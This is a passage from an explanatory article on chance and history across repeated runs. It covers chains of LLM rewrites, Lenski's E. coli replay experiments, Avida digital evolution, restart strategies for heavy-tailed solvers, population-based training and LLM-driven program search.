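The second case is essentially Pólya's urn with a large starting stock, so the human text limits how far the share can move, but nothing pulls it back. In the third case, the human text pulls the share towards 50% in every generation. The calculation assumes that models copy proportions faithfully. A model that favours some words over others would also push the share in the same direction in every replicate.

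### Text passed along a chain

Language models can influence one another without any training, as when one model rewrites a text, a second rewrites the result, and so on. The weights stay fixed, so early chance changes can affect later versions only through the text.

A researcher can test whether the end of such a chain depends on its start by running chains from texts that differ in some measurable way, such as how positive they are, and comparing the final scores. The end depends on the start if the initial differences remain, but if all the chains end near one value, the model and its instructions determine that property.

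*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez et al., 2024) ran chains of this kind with several models and instructions. Texts converged on common end states more strongly under open-ended instructions than under tightly constrained ones, and toxicity converged more strongly than length. This is broadly what iterated-learning theory predicts, since a learner's own biases matter more when the text it receives constrains it less. A text's tone can therefore come mostly from the model while its length still reflects the original.

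## Replayed evolution in bacteria and digital organisms

Each generation in an evolving population starts from what the last one passed on, as in a chain of rewritten texts. In 1989, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if someone replayed the history of life from an earlier point. He thought the living world would turn out very differently, but he also thought nobody could do the experiment. Biologists have since done it on a small scale, mostly with microbes, which multiply several times a day and can survive freezing.

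Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, describe three designs:

- In a *parallel replay*, identical populations evolve separately under identical conditions. These are replicates in the usual sense.
- In an *analytic replay*, researchers restart one population from frozen samples of different ages and count how often a particular outcome recurs.
- In a *historical difference experiment*, populations with different pasts evolve under the same new conditions.

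An analytic replay resembles a branching experiment, except that researchers cannot reproduce the same mutations. It therefore shows how the probability of an outcome changed over a population's history, and researchers need many restarts from each sample to estimate that probability.

### Twelve populations from one ancestor

In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone, a group of genetically identical cells. Each population lives in a flask of broth with a little glucose. Every day, a researcher moves 1% of the population to fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. The laboratory freezes a sample every 500 generations. By 2020 the experiment had passed 73,000 generations, according to *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*.

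The bacteria don't exchange genes and no bacteria enter the flasks from outside, so all new variation comes from mutation. As in the Moran process, chance can eliminate even a helpful mutation while it is rare. If only one cell carries the mutation at the time of a transfer, that cell has a 99% chance of being left behind.

To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with the ancestor and see which grow faster. All twelve populations improved quickly at first and then more slowly. Zachary Blount, who works on the experiment, reported in American Scientist (2017) that their fitness levels were very similar but not identical by generation 60,000. All twelve also evolved larger cells and lost the ability to feed on the sugar ribose. Many of the same genes mutated across the populations, but the exact DNA changes were rarely the same. Half of the populations evolved much higher mutation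 rates.

The populations differed far more in unfamiliar conditions, much like trained networks with equal test scores. Blount (2011) reports in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* that after 2,000 generations, the populations' fitness gains varied about a hundred times as much on maltose and lactose, which were absent from the broth, as on glucose.

### Growth on citrate

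One population eventually evolved to feed on citrate. The broth contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, because citrate helps the bacteria absorb iron. *E. coli* can feed on citrate without oxygen, but normally can't take it into the cell when oxygen is present. Bacteria with a weak ability to do so appeared after about 31,500 generations. Better citrate users became the majority shortly after generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold. None of the other eleven populations had evolved the ability after more than 65,000 generations.

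The researchers first noticed the change in January 2003, when one flask was much cloudier than the rest. Contamination had caused every earlier cloudy flask, so they discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks, the new flask was cloudy too. Tests showed that the bacteria were *E. coli* and carried mutations found only in that population.

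The ability might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time in any population, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. If a single rare mutation was enough, citrate users should appear equally often in replays from early and late samples. If earlier mutations were necessary, or at least helped, citrate users should appear more often in replays from later samples.

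Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, restarted the population from 16 points in its history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Bacteria that could use citrate appeared only in replays from generation 20,000 or later. None appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. The researchers concluded that by generation 20,000 the population had acquired at least one *potentiating* mutation, which made the ability to use citrate more likely to evolve.

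The failures with early cells would not have supported this conclusion on their own. By generation 31,500, the twelve populations together had produced roughly 20 trillion new cells. A mutation that occurs once in 10 trillion cells would have happened about twice among them, which is compatible with one success, but a test of 17.4 trillion cells would miss it about 18% of the time. The stronger evidence is that later clones produced citrate users significantly more often than early ones. The earlier mutations made the ability possible, but it remained very rare.

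Blount later sequenced 29 clones from the population. The bacteria first gained the ability to grow on citrate when a DNA duplication placed a copy of an inactive transporter gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. Extra copies of this arrangement then made growth on citrate more efficient. Three separate lineages had coexisted for over 10,000 generations before the ability appeared. Clones from all three could evolve it, but some lineages did so more readily, which suggests that several earlier mutations contributed.

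Blount explained potentiation as an increase in the rate of mutations that allow growth on citrate. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that competition also mattered. The ability to grow on citrate would have been slightly useful to the ancestor, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were spreading quickly then. A citrate user that grows 1% faster than its parent still loses ground if its competitors have gained 10%. Adaptation to glucose then made the ability harmful for a while. Later mutations made it slightly useful again, when competition had eased enough for weak citrate users to survive and improve.

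The other eleven populations may still be able to evolve citrate use. The 2018 review by Blount and colleagues mentions a later study that obtained new citrate users from *E. coli* through long, intense selection for that ability. How heavily an outcome depends on history can therefore vary with the form of selection.

### Lineages that lost an early lead

Replays can also show whether an early advantage predicts the eventual winner. In another of Lenski's populations, several lineages were competing at generation 500, and one had taken over by about generation 1,500. Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived two clones from the winning lineage and two from lineages that died out (*Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, 2011). At generation 500, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers and would have disappeared within about 350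 generations if that gap had persisted.

The winners might have been lucky, getting an unusually good mutation in time. Or they might have been more *evolvable*, meaning they could be expected to gain more fitness from further evolution. To find out, Woods and colleagues started ten new populations from each of the four clones and let them evolve separately for 883 generations, about as long as the lineages had originally coexisted. They then competed the evolved bacteria from the two sides against each other.

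| Stage of the replay | Average fitness of eventual winners relative to eventual losers |
|---|---|
| Start | −6.3% |
| After the first helpful mutation had spread on each side | −4.5% |
| After 883 generations | +2.1% |

The eventual winners tended to overtake the others even when evolution started again with new mutations. Less fit bacteria often improve faster because they have more left to gain, but that alone would only close the gap. The overtaking suggests that the two groups also differed in which improvements were available to them.

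Woods and colleagues traced part of this difference to two genes, *spoT* and *topA*. Mutations in *spoT*, which affects the activity of many other genes, arose in 6 of the 20 replays from eventual winners and in none of the 20 from eventual losers. One such mutation raises the ancestor's fitness by about 9%. It gave a similar benefit to bacteria with the winners' mutation in *topA*, a gene that affects how tightly DNA is coiled, but little or no benefit to bacteria with the losers' *topA* mutation. The two *topA* mutations alter neighbouring positions in the same protein, and the losers' mutation was helpful by itself. Biologists call it *epistasis* when one mutation changes the effect of another.

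This is direct evidence that a lead can disappear because of the same change that helped create it. But it is a single case, and the researchers chose the clones already knowing which lineages had won. The final 2.1% is an average, and some descendants of the eventual losers still beat some descendants of the eventual winners. The *spoT* mutations can't explain the whole result, since 14 of the winners' 20 replays had no *spoT* mutation.

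The winners also needed to survive long enough for their greater potential to matter. A breeder who kept only the fittest clones at generation 500 would have discarded them. The same problem arises with self-modifying agents when an agent's own score is a poor predictor of its descendants' success.

Later work shows that selection can favour evolvability more systematically. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Barnett and colleagues in which populations of another bacterium, *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, had to switch repeatedly between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a short, repeated stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and acted as a reversible switch. Selection repeatedly favoured the ability to change in this experiment, whereas in Lenski's constant environment the more evolvable lineage won only because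 its later mutations were better.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

The replays of the citrate population and of the competing lineages concern particular events. In 1995, Travisano and colleagues instead measured how much the past contributes to a trait in general. They took one clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and used each clone to start three new populations. These 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose.

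*How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms* (Bundy, Ofria and Lenski, 2021) explains how this design separates three contributions. *Adaptation* is the change in the average across all populations. *Chance* is the variation among populations with the same ancestor, which began identical and lived under the same conditions. *History* is the variation between groups with different ancestors.

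Here is an invented example with three ancestors and two traits:

| Ancestor | Fitness at the start | Fitness of its three descendants | Neutral trait at the start | Neutral trait in its three descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.18, 1.20, 1.22 | 0.6 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.19, 1.21, 1.23 | 0.8 | 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.20, 1.22, 1.24 | 1.0 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 |

Average fitness rises from 0.80 to 1.21, so adaptation contributes 0.41. Within each group, the standard deviation is 0.02, which is the effect of chance. The group averages are 1.20, 1.21 and 1.22, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Chance alone would make averages of three populations vary by about 0.02/√3 ≈ 0.012, so there is no sign of an effect of history. The neutral trait's overall average doesn't change, so it shows no adaptation. Chance contributes a standard deviation of 0.05, and the group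 averages still differ as much as their ancestors did.

In general, with *n* populations per ancestor,

variance due to history = variance of the group averages − (variance due to chance)/*n*

With only one population per ancestor, a researcher could not separate the effects of chance from those of history. Similarly, a researcher who fine-tunes each pretrained model only once can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

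The twelve clones differed greatly in fitness on maltose at first, but their descendants quickly converged. Chance and history mattered more for cell size, which was not under direct selection. Selection moves fitness towards a common level, much as the prior does in a chain of sampling learners, so early differences fade. Neutral traits lack this pressure, so they keep inherited differences and accumulate new ones.

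The 2018 review found that traces of history often remained in the DNA after fitness had converged. Selection can't always remove differences in fitness either. In one experiment the review describes, two closely related viruses differed in how much further they could adapt, because their earlier evolution had given them different possible improvements.

### Digital organisms in Avida

Travisano and colleagues suggested that a much longer evolutionary history might leave effects that even strong selection could not remove. Testing this with bacteria could take decades, but digital organisms evolve much faster. In the software platform Avida, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Programs that perform certain logical operations receive extra resources, which let them reproduce faster. Researchers control all the conditions and can reconstruct every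 lineage exactly.

In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), Wagenaar and Adami moved evolved digital organisms to new environments. The populations adapted quickly, but their history still affected their fitness. When the new environment resembled the old one, adaptation was slower and history had a greater effect. Adaptation mattered more when the environments were dissimilar.

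Bundy and colleagues also varied the length of the populations' evolutionary history. They started ten populations from the same program, which could copy itself but could not perform any of the 38 operations that the environment rewarded. The populations evolved for 500,000 *updates*, Avida's unit of time, or about 66,000 generations on average. All of them improved, but they reached very different fitness levels, and the differences grew over time. Identical populations evolving under identical conditions therefore do not always reach similar fitness, although they did in Lenski's experiment.

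The researchers took the most common program from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates. Each of these 30 programs founded ten populations in each of two new environments, and the resulting 600 populations evolved for another 100,000 updates. One environment rewarded the 38 old operations and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones.

| New environment | After a short past (20,000 updates) | After a long past (500,000 updates) |
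|---|---|---|
| Old and new operations rewarded | Adaptation contributed several times as much to fitness as history | History contributed as much as adaptation, or slightly more |
| Only new operations rewarded | Adaptation contributed more than history | Adaptation still contributed more than history |

The abilities the programs had already evolved can explain this difference. Suppose one program can perform 30 of the old operations and another only 20. Where the old operations still earn rewards, the first program keeps its lead and both have fewer rewards left to gain. Where only new operations earn rewards, the lead brings no immediate benefit, although some of the old code may help in building new abilities. In this second environment, adaptation contributed more than even the longest history within a few thousand updates.

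Part of history's greater role in the first environment came from earlier improvements that were still useful. The second stage also lasted only a fifth as long as the longest period of earlier evolution, so weaker populations might have caught up later. The result therefore doesn't show that history permanently limited the populations. Genome length, which was under little selection, followed a simpler pattern. Differences between ancestors grew with the length of their earlier evolution and persisted in both new environments.

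Digital replays can also identify the events that change what a population is likely to evolve. Ferguson (2024) studied the evolution of learning in digital organisms and found that every lineage in the study had single mutations that changed learning from a rare outcome to a nearly certain one. In the citrate population, by contrast, the ability to use citrate rarely evolved even after the earlier mutations, so potentiation can range from slightly changing the odds of an outcome to making it nearly certain.

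### Later replays with bacteria

*Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (2022) separated the effects of distant and recent history. It used four natural strains of *E. coli* that had diverged over a long time. The researchers left one version of each strain unchanged and made three others, each with a different helpful mutation from an earlier experiment. They evolved three populations of every version in each of four environments for 2,000 generations, 192 populations in total. Both kinds of history affected final fitness, but only the recent mutations had predictable effects.

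A long history can also affect how readily a population regains a trait it has lost. *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* (2019) tested bacteria from Lenski's experiment after 50,000 generations without antibiotics. The bacteria had tended to lose some of their natural resistance to four drugs. How well they could evolve resistance again when exposed to those drugs depended on their genetic history.

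Replicate populations can evolve similarly even when the benefit of a mutation depends on earlier ones. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) reports both very similar evolution across populations and many mutations that were useful only after certain others. This can happen if mutation B helps only after mutation A, and A spreads in every population, because all of them can then acquire B.

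### Sex, environments and blind mutation

Most of these experiments use organisms that reproduce without exchanging genes, so a helpful mutation remains tied to the rest of the genome in which it arose. In the population that Woods and colleagues studied, the losing lineages could not exchange their *topA* mutation for the winners' version. With sexual reproduction, offspring could inherit *topA* from one lineage and other helpful mutations from another, so an early combination would be less likely to limit later evolution. Interactions between genes could still make some combinations harmful.

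The simple environments also affect the results. Blount points out that evolution should repeat itself if an environment offers few ways to survive and reproduce, or if the ancestor was already disposed to respond in one way. Lenski's broth was designed to offer mainly one opportunity, growth on glucose, and all twelve populations began with the same genes. Their similar gains in fitness don't show that bacteria with other ancestors, or in a more varied environment, would end up equally alike. Twelve populations also give only a rough estimate of how often rare outcomes occur. One of the twelve evolved to use citrate, which is compatible with a true probability of about 0.2% to 38% over the same period.

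Finally, mutations in these experiments occur regardless of whether they are useful, so a useful combination has to build up through intermediate steps that survive, or arise all at once by luck. A method that uses some knowledge of the problem to propose changes could make several related changes at once and might not need the intermediate steps. But if its proposals always favour the same kinds of change, every replicate could miss the same improvement.

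## Running times, restarts and populations in search algorithms

In many search problems, a program can check whether an answer is correct, so a run can continue until it finds a correct one. Repeated runs then differ mainly in how long they take. Since a single run may be unusually fast or slow, researchers describe a search method by the probability F(*t*) that a run succeeds within *t* steps, for every *t*.

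### Heavy tails

In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) studied solvers that build an answer one piece at a time and *backtrack*, undoing earlier choices, when they reach a contradiction. The researchers made these solvers choose at random between options that their usual rules ranked about equally. They then ran a solver 10,000 times on the same problem.

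One problem was to complete an 11 × 11 grid, 30% of it already filled in, so that no symbol appeared twice in any row or column. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% hadn't finished after 100,000. For a school timetable, 80% of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, while 5% were unfinished after a million. As the researchers added runs for the grid, the median stayed at 1 backtrack, but the average never settled because an occasional very long run kept changing it.

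These running times have a *heavy tail*. If T is the running time, then for large *t*

P(T > *t*) ≈ C × *t*^(−α), with 0 < α < 2

where C is a constant. With α = 0.5, waiting 100 times as long reduces the share of unfinished runs only to a tenth. If α is 1 or less, the average running time is infinite. Gomes and colleagues estimated values between 0.10 and 0.67 for eight combinations of problem and solver. Strictly, the average is finite because a solver eventually runs out of possibilities to try, but that limit is usually far beyond any practical run. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) uses a broader definition, which includes any tail that shrinks more slowly than every exponential.

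An unlucky early choice can produce such a tail. Suppose a run enters a dead end of depth *d* with probability 1/2ᵈ, and needs 4ᵈ steps to get out. The chance that it needs more than 4ᵈ steps is 1/2ᵈ, which equals (4ᵈ)^(−0.5), so α is 0.5. Gomes and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in real problems, where a few critical choices largely determine the rest. A run that gets one of these wrong can spend a very long time changing details that don't matter.

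They found no heavy tails in problems that had no solution. They also found none when they solved a planning problem by *local search*, which starts with a complete guess and repeatedly changes it. A backtracking solver's running times did have a heavy tail on the same problem.

### When restarting helps

Suppose a program abandons every run that hasn't succeeded after *t* steps and starts again with a new seed. It needs 1/F(*t*) runs on average, and each takes at most *t* steps, so the expected total is at most

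*t* / F(*t*)

For example, suppose each run of a search succeeds within 100 steps with probability 0.2 and otherwise never succeeds. A single run fails four times in five, however long it continues. With a restart every 100 steps, the search takes at most 100/0.2 = 500 steps on average. After 20 runs, or 2,000 steps, the chance that it still hasn't succeeded is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

To see when restarting helps in general, let M be the average running time without restarts. Let *m* be the average time a run uses up to the cutoff *t*, and R the average further time needed by a run that is unfinished at that point. Then

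M = *m* + (1 − F(*t*)) × R

With restarts, the average running time becomes *m*/F(*t*). Substituting for *m* shows that this is less than M exactly when R is greater than M. Restarting therefore saves time if an unfinished run is expected to need more time to finish than a new run would. It makes no difference if the chance of success is the same at every step, as when someone rolls a die until a six appears.

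The choice of cutoff can matter enormously. Gomes and colleagues tried several on a problem of planning deliveries by truck and aeroplane:

| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeeded | Average total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

The best of these cutoffs abandoned more than 99% of runs, and it worked because a few runs finished very quickly. The original solver, which made no random choices, took 108 minutes on this problem. With randomness and restarts, the average was 95 seconds. On another problem, where the researchers found no sign of a heavy tail, the time fell only from 30 minutes to 23.

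Restarting wastes progress when runs take a fairly predictable time. *Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives the case of a running time spread evenly between two limits. If those limits are 100 and 300 steps, a run takes 200 steps on average. With a cutoff of 200, half the runs are cut off and must start again, and the average rises to 350. Restarts also slowed every method tested on the Market Split Problem, a standard puzzle for solvers, in *Counting-Based Search* (2014). A program can reduce this waste by restarting only the search and keeping what it has learned, such as which variables cause the most conflicts.

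### A schedule for unknown running times

The best cutoff depends on F(*t*), which is usually unknown. Doubling the cutoff after each failure avoids the need to know F(*t*), but can make the expected total running time infinite. In the example with a 0.2 chance of success, each failure doubles the cutoff for the next run, while the chance of needing that run falls only by a fifth. The expected time spent on each successive run therefore grows by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

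In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proposed a schedule that works for any distribution of running times. The cutoffs are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

The schedule grows by repeating the sequence so far and then adding the next power of two. By the time the first run of length 8 ends, there have been eight runs of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, for a total of eight steps at each length. Whichever cutoff is best, a fair share of the time goes to runs of about that length.

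If the best possible strategy takes L steps on average, this schedule takes at most a constant multiple of L × log L. No schedule chosen without knowledge of the distribution can guarantee a better growth rate. In the earlier example, if every successful run takes exactly 100 steps, the schedule needs about 3,900 steps on average, nearly eight times the 500 needed with the best cutoff.

Gomes and colleagues found the 1993 schedule often too slow in practice and preferred a fixed cutoff based on earlier runs. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) developed ways to choose one schedule for a whole set of related problems. Ashur and Har-Peled show that a very simple rule, drawing each cutoff *t* at random with probability proportional to 1/*t*², has essentially the same guarantee as the 1993 schedule.

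### When a population converges too soon

An evolutionary search can get stuck even with many candidates because selection makes them alike, a problem called *premature convergence*. In the earlier three-bit example, 111 scores 3, 000 scores 2 and every other block scores 0. Suppose a population of 32 contains one 000 but no 111, and in each generation copies of the better half replace the worse half. Without mutation, the copies of 000 double every generation and fill the population after five. At the start, a block such as 011 needed only one mutation to become 111, but once every candidate is 000, all three bits have to change at once to reach 111.

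A larger population is more likely to contain the best solution, or something close to it, from the start. A population of 5 random blocks includes 111 about 49% of the time, and a population of 20 about 93% of the time. But a generation of 20 takes four times as much computation as a generation of 5, and if an early leader takes over, doubling the population delays the takeover by only one generation.

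Researchers can also divide the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. A 000 in one group then can't displace a 011 in another until a copy of the 000 migrates there. The groups behave like one population if migration is too frequent, but if it is too rare, each is a small, isolated population that may never receive a better solution found elsewhere.

Another remedy is an archive that keeps the best candidate of each type, with types defined by some feature other than the score. If the feature is the number of 1s, the archive keeps one block with two 1s no matter how high 000 scores, and a single mutation can turn that block into 111. But someone has to choose features that preserve useful differences, and the search spends time on types that may not lead to better candidates. Four features with ten levels each make 10,000 types.

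### Choosing which runs to continue

*Successive halving* divides computing time among training runs in a similar way. It starts many runs, usually with different hyperparameters, and repeatedly stops the worse half. For example, 16 runs train for one epoch, the best 8 for two more, the best 4 for four more, the best 2 for eight more and the last one for 16 more. This takes 80 epochs in total, whereas training all 16 runs for the full 31 epochs would take 496.

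The danger is that learning curves can cross. Suppose that after *t* epochs run A scores 80*t*/(*t* + 2) and run B scores 100*t*/(*t* + 5):

| Epochs | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 48.0 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 31 | 75.2 | 86.1 |

Any direct comparison before epoch 10 favours A, although B would finish almost 11 points ahead. Early selection would have discarded the eventual winners among Lenski's bacteria in the same way. Waiting until epoch 15 would keep B, but training all 16 runs that far takes 240 epochs. *Hyperband*, a later method, runs several versions of successive halving, some with many runs and early cuts, others with fewer runs and later cuts.

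*Population-based training* (PBT) replaces weak runs instead of just stopping them. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained a group of networks in parallel and compared them at regular intervals. A weak network copied the weights and hyperparameters of a better one, made small random changes to the hyperparameters and continued training. This raised the average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of 3D games, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, compared with the same number of independent runs with random hyperparameters. Part of the benefit came from luck, because a network that happened to explore well passed its weights on to others.

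Jaderberg and colleagues found that populations of ten or fewer networks gave more variable and sometimes worse results, which they attribute to a lack of diversity. Populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains, with diminishing returns beyond that.

In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) found that PBT's early lead can disappear in longer training. They trained 32 networks to control simulated robots, comparing them every million steps, and repeated each experiment with seven seeds. On a two-legged walking task, PBT's best network scored 3,822 after 50 million steps, compared with 3,309 for independent runs with random hyperparameters. After a billion steps, PBT reached only 3,870, while the independent runs reached 7,005. The independent runs also finished ahead on three of the other four tasks.

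One cause was the learning rate. Lowering it often improves the score quickly because the network refines its current solution, but it also makes the network less likely to find a better one. Frequent selection therefore keeps favouring lower learning rates. The other cause was the copying itself. When Doulazmi and colleagues gave every network the same fixed hyperparameters, so that the networks differed only by chance, PBT still did worse than independent runs on some tasks. It did better on two others, so copying lucky networks can also help.

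Later methods are designed to keep PBT's fast start without its early commitment. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) selects some networks by how fast they are improving instead of by their current scores. It outperformed PBT on ImageNet and matched a hand-tuned learning-rate schedule.

Doulazmi and colleagues divided their 32 networks into four groups, with selection every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. Networks could migrate between groups, but a group with infrequent selection received only the weights of networks from groups with more frequent selection, not their hyperparameters, because these might favour short-term gains. On the walking task, this method scored 3,852 after 50 million steps and 9,545 after a billion. Removing migration, or letting hyperparameters pass in both directions, worsened the results.

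The best interval between selections varies by task. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, therefore start with an interval of 1% of the training budget, then double it and restart whenever progress stalls. At each restart, about half the networks get new random weights. The others keep their old weights, shrunk to a fifth of their size, with random noise added.

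With eight networks on each of eight tasks, this method outperformed random search, a parallel version of successive halving and five earlier forms of PBT with untuned intervals. When each earlier form could use the best of four intervals for each task, which took four times as much computation, one of them scored slightly higher than this method, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In further tests on four of the tasks, keeping the interval fixed reduced performance considerably, as did copying the old weights unchanged at each restart or discarding them all.

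## Repeated runs of program search by language models

In program search by language models, a language model supplies the mutations. Each prompt describes the problem and includes one or more earlier programs with their scores, and the programs that the search selects go into later prompts. The model's weights do not change, so an early accident can have a lasting effect only through the programs that the search keeps and reuses.

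FunSearch (2024) used this loop to find new mathematical constructions, and Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) extended it to larger programs and more kinds of problem. Published results usually describe the best run and leave out how much the runs varied. According to *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026), FunSearch's developers reported a success rate of 4 in 140 runs, while AlphaEvolve's developers gave a single number for a well-known circle-packing problem. At FunSearch's rate, someone repeating the search would need 24 runs for an even chance of at least one success and over 100 for a 95% chance.

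### Why some runs stall

Xing and colleagues called Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, 512 times in a row. The search was *greedy*, meaning that each call changed the best program so far, and the new version replaced it only if it scored higher. They repeated this ten times on each of three geometry problems, with scores scaled so that 1 matches a leading published solution. They then read the programs to find out why some runs had stopped improving.

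In the circle-packing problem, a program must fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The model wrote two kinds of program. One kind placed equal circles in rows by fixed rules and never scored above about 0.89. The other passed such a layout to a numerical optimiser from SciPy, a Python library, which adjusted every position and radius and scored close to 1. Nine of the ten runs finished above 0.99, all with the optimiser. In one of them, the optimiser appeared at generation 13, and the score rose from 0.56 to 0.84 in a single step and to 0.998 by generation 24. In the tenth run, the model was still revising rows at generation 437, with a score of 0.82. It first used the optimiser at generation 438, and the score rose to 0.98.

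The same optimiser held runs back on another problem, arranging 16 points to make the smallest distance between any two as large as possible relative to the largest. The three best runs used a simple formula that puts 5 points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one, a layout that can score at most about 0.960. Six runs ended with an optimiser that had settled on a poorer arrangement, and scored between 0.58 and 0.95. One of these reached 0.675 at generation 8 and did not improve in the remaining 504 generations.

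For the third problem, a program must place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Early in one run, the search settled on a program that penalised points outside the triangle instead of forbidding them. That program scored 0.264, and 465 of its next 466 variants gave invalid answers. Another run reached 0.951 with a program that strictly enforced the boundary and started from 100 different arrangements.

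These runs stalled for much the same reason as the three-bit search that reached 000 before 111. A program based on a new approach had to beat the current best on its first attempt, even if a few rounds of refinement would have improved it a lot. Some of the optimisers also used random numbers, so a new program might have to beat an old one's lucky result.

However, a language model can replace an entire method in one step, which random bit flips rarely do, so a stalled run may be slow rather than locked in. If the tenth circle-packing run had stopped at generation 400, it would have looked as stuck as the run that stayed at 0.675. The 504 calls without an improvement in the run that stayed at 0.675 show only that the chance of an improvement was probably below about 0.6% per call.

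### Many short runs or a few long ones

A fixed number of calls can pay for one long run or many short ones. Even within a run, the search can request several new versions of the same parent before choosing the next parent. With *T* generations of *N* new versions each, a greedy run uses *T* × *N* calls. Xing and colleagues found that the average best score, *V*, roughly followed

log(1 − *V*) = β₀ + *a* log *T* + *b* log *N* + *c* log *T* × log *N*

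The left side is the remaining gap to a score of 1. If *c* is strongly negative, the gap is smallest when *T* and *N* are both fairly large. If *c* is near zero, the best choice of *T* and *N* tends towards an extreme.

According to the fitted formula, the best way to divide 512 calls on the problem of spacing 16 points is about 15 generations of 33 versions for Qwen3-8B, and about 56 generations of 9 for Qwen3-14B, a larger model of the same family. On the triangle problem, the best division according to the formula is 512 generations of a single version. Qwen3-8B's average score on that problem was 0.34 when all the calls were used in one generation, compared with 0.67 for the best division tested. The formula describes these experiments well, but it lacks a theory that would let someone choose the division for a new problem.

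None of these divisions protects a run from committing to a poor approach, so Xing and colleagues also spread the 512 calls over ten parallel runs. They decided which run got the next call with a *bandit* rule, named after slot machines. Such a rule favours runs that have scored well but still gives some calls to runs that have had few. The test covered eight combinations of model and problem:

| How the search used 512 calls | Average score over the eight combinations |
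|---|---|
| Best of three published methods in each combination | 0.80 |
| Greedy search with the best division of calls | 0.82 |
| Ten runs with equal shares | 0.84 |
| Ten runs under Thompson sampling, a bandit rule | 0.89 |
| Ten runs under the best of three bandit rules in each combination | 0.90 |

Xing and colleagues report a gain of 12.3%, which is the difference between the top and bottom rows. Part of this gain comes simply from having ten runs. This fits the theory of restarts, since a new run often has better prospects than one that has stalled.

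The evidence that the bandit rule itself helps is weaker. Thompson sampling's whole advantage over equal shares comes from the triangle problem, where it scored 0.87 against 0.72 with one model and 0.44 against 0.20 with another. Its standard errors there were 0.17 and 0.21, about as large as the differences. The bandit rules did reach good scores sooner. On the point-spacing problem with Qwen3-8B, one of them needed 92 calls to reach 0.95 reliably, while choosing runs at random took 132 and greedy search took 485.

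In Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, the comparison is between complete search methods. They ran OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and EvoX 40 times each on five tasks, for up to 200 iterations per run and with the same language model. OpenEvolve keeps several separate groups of programs, AdaEvolve adapts its search as it goes, and EvoX also evolves its own rule for selecting programs. Because they had recorded every score, they could calculate what any smaller number of runs, stopped at any point, would have achieved on average. With 800 proposals to spend, these divisions did best on three tasks from computer systems research:

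| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism (placing language models on servers) | 4 runs × 196 iterations | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
| Cloudcast (sending data between cloud regions cheaply) | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |
| Transaction scheduling | 4 × 198 | 13 × 60 | 19 × 40 |

The advice for EvoX and OpenEvolve on Prism looks contradictory, but following it makes little difference to the score. Single full-length EvoX runs averaged 26.254, and the best of all 40 runs scored 26.256. For OpenEvolve the figures were 26.240 and 26.256. When nearly every run reaches the same score, small chance differences in the data can determine which division comes out best. Oved and colleagues found the best divisions only after doing all 40 runs, and they call predicting them an open problem.

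### When the winner depends on the number of runs

Suppose one search method always scores 10, while another has a 90% chance of scoring 5 and a 10% chance of scoring 20. The first has the higher average, 10 to 6.5. But if researchers run each method 40 times and keep the best program, the second has a 98.5% chance of winning, because a single score of 20 is enough.

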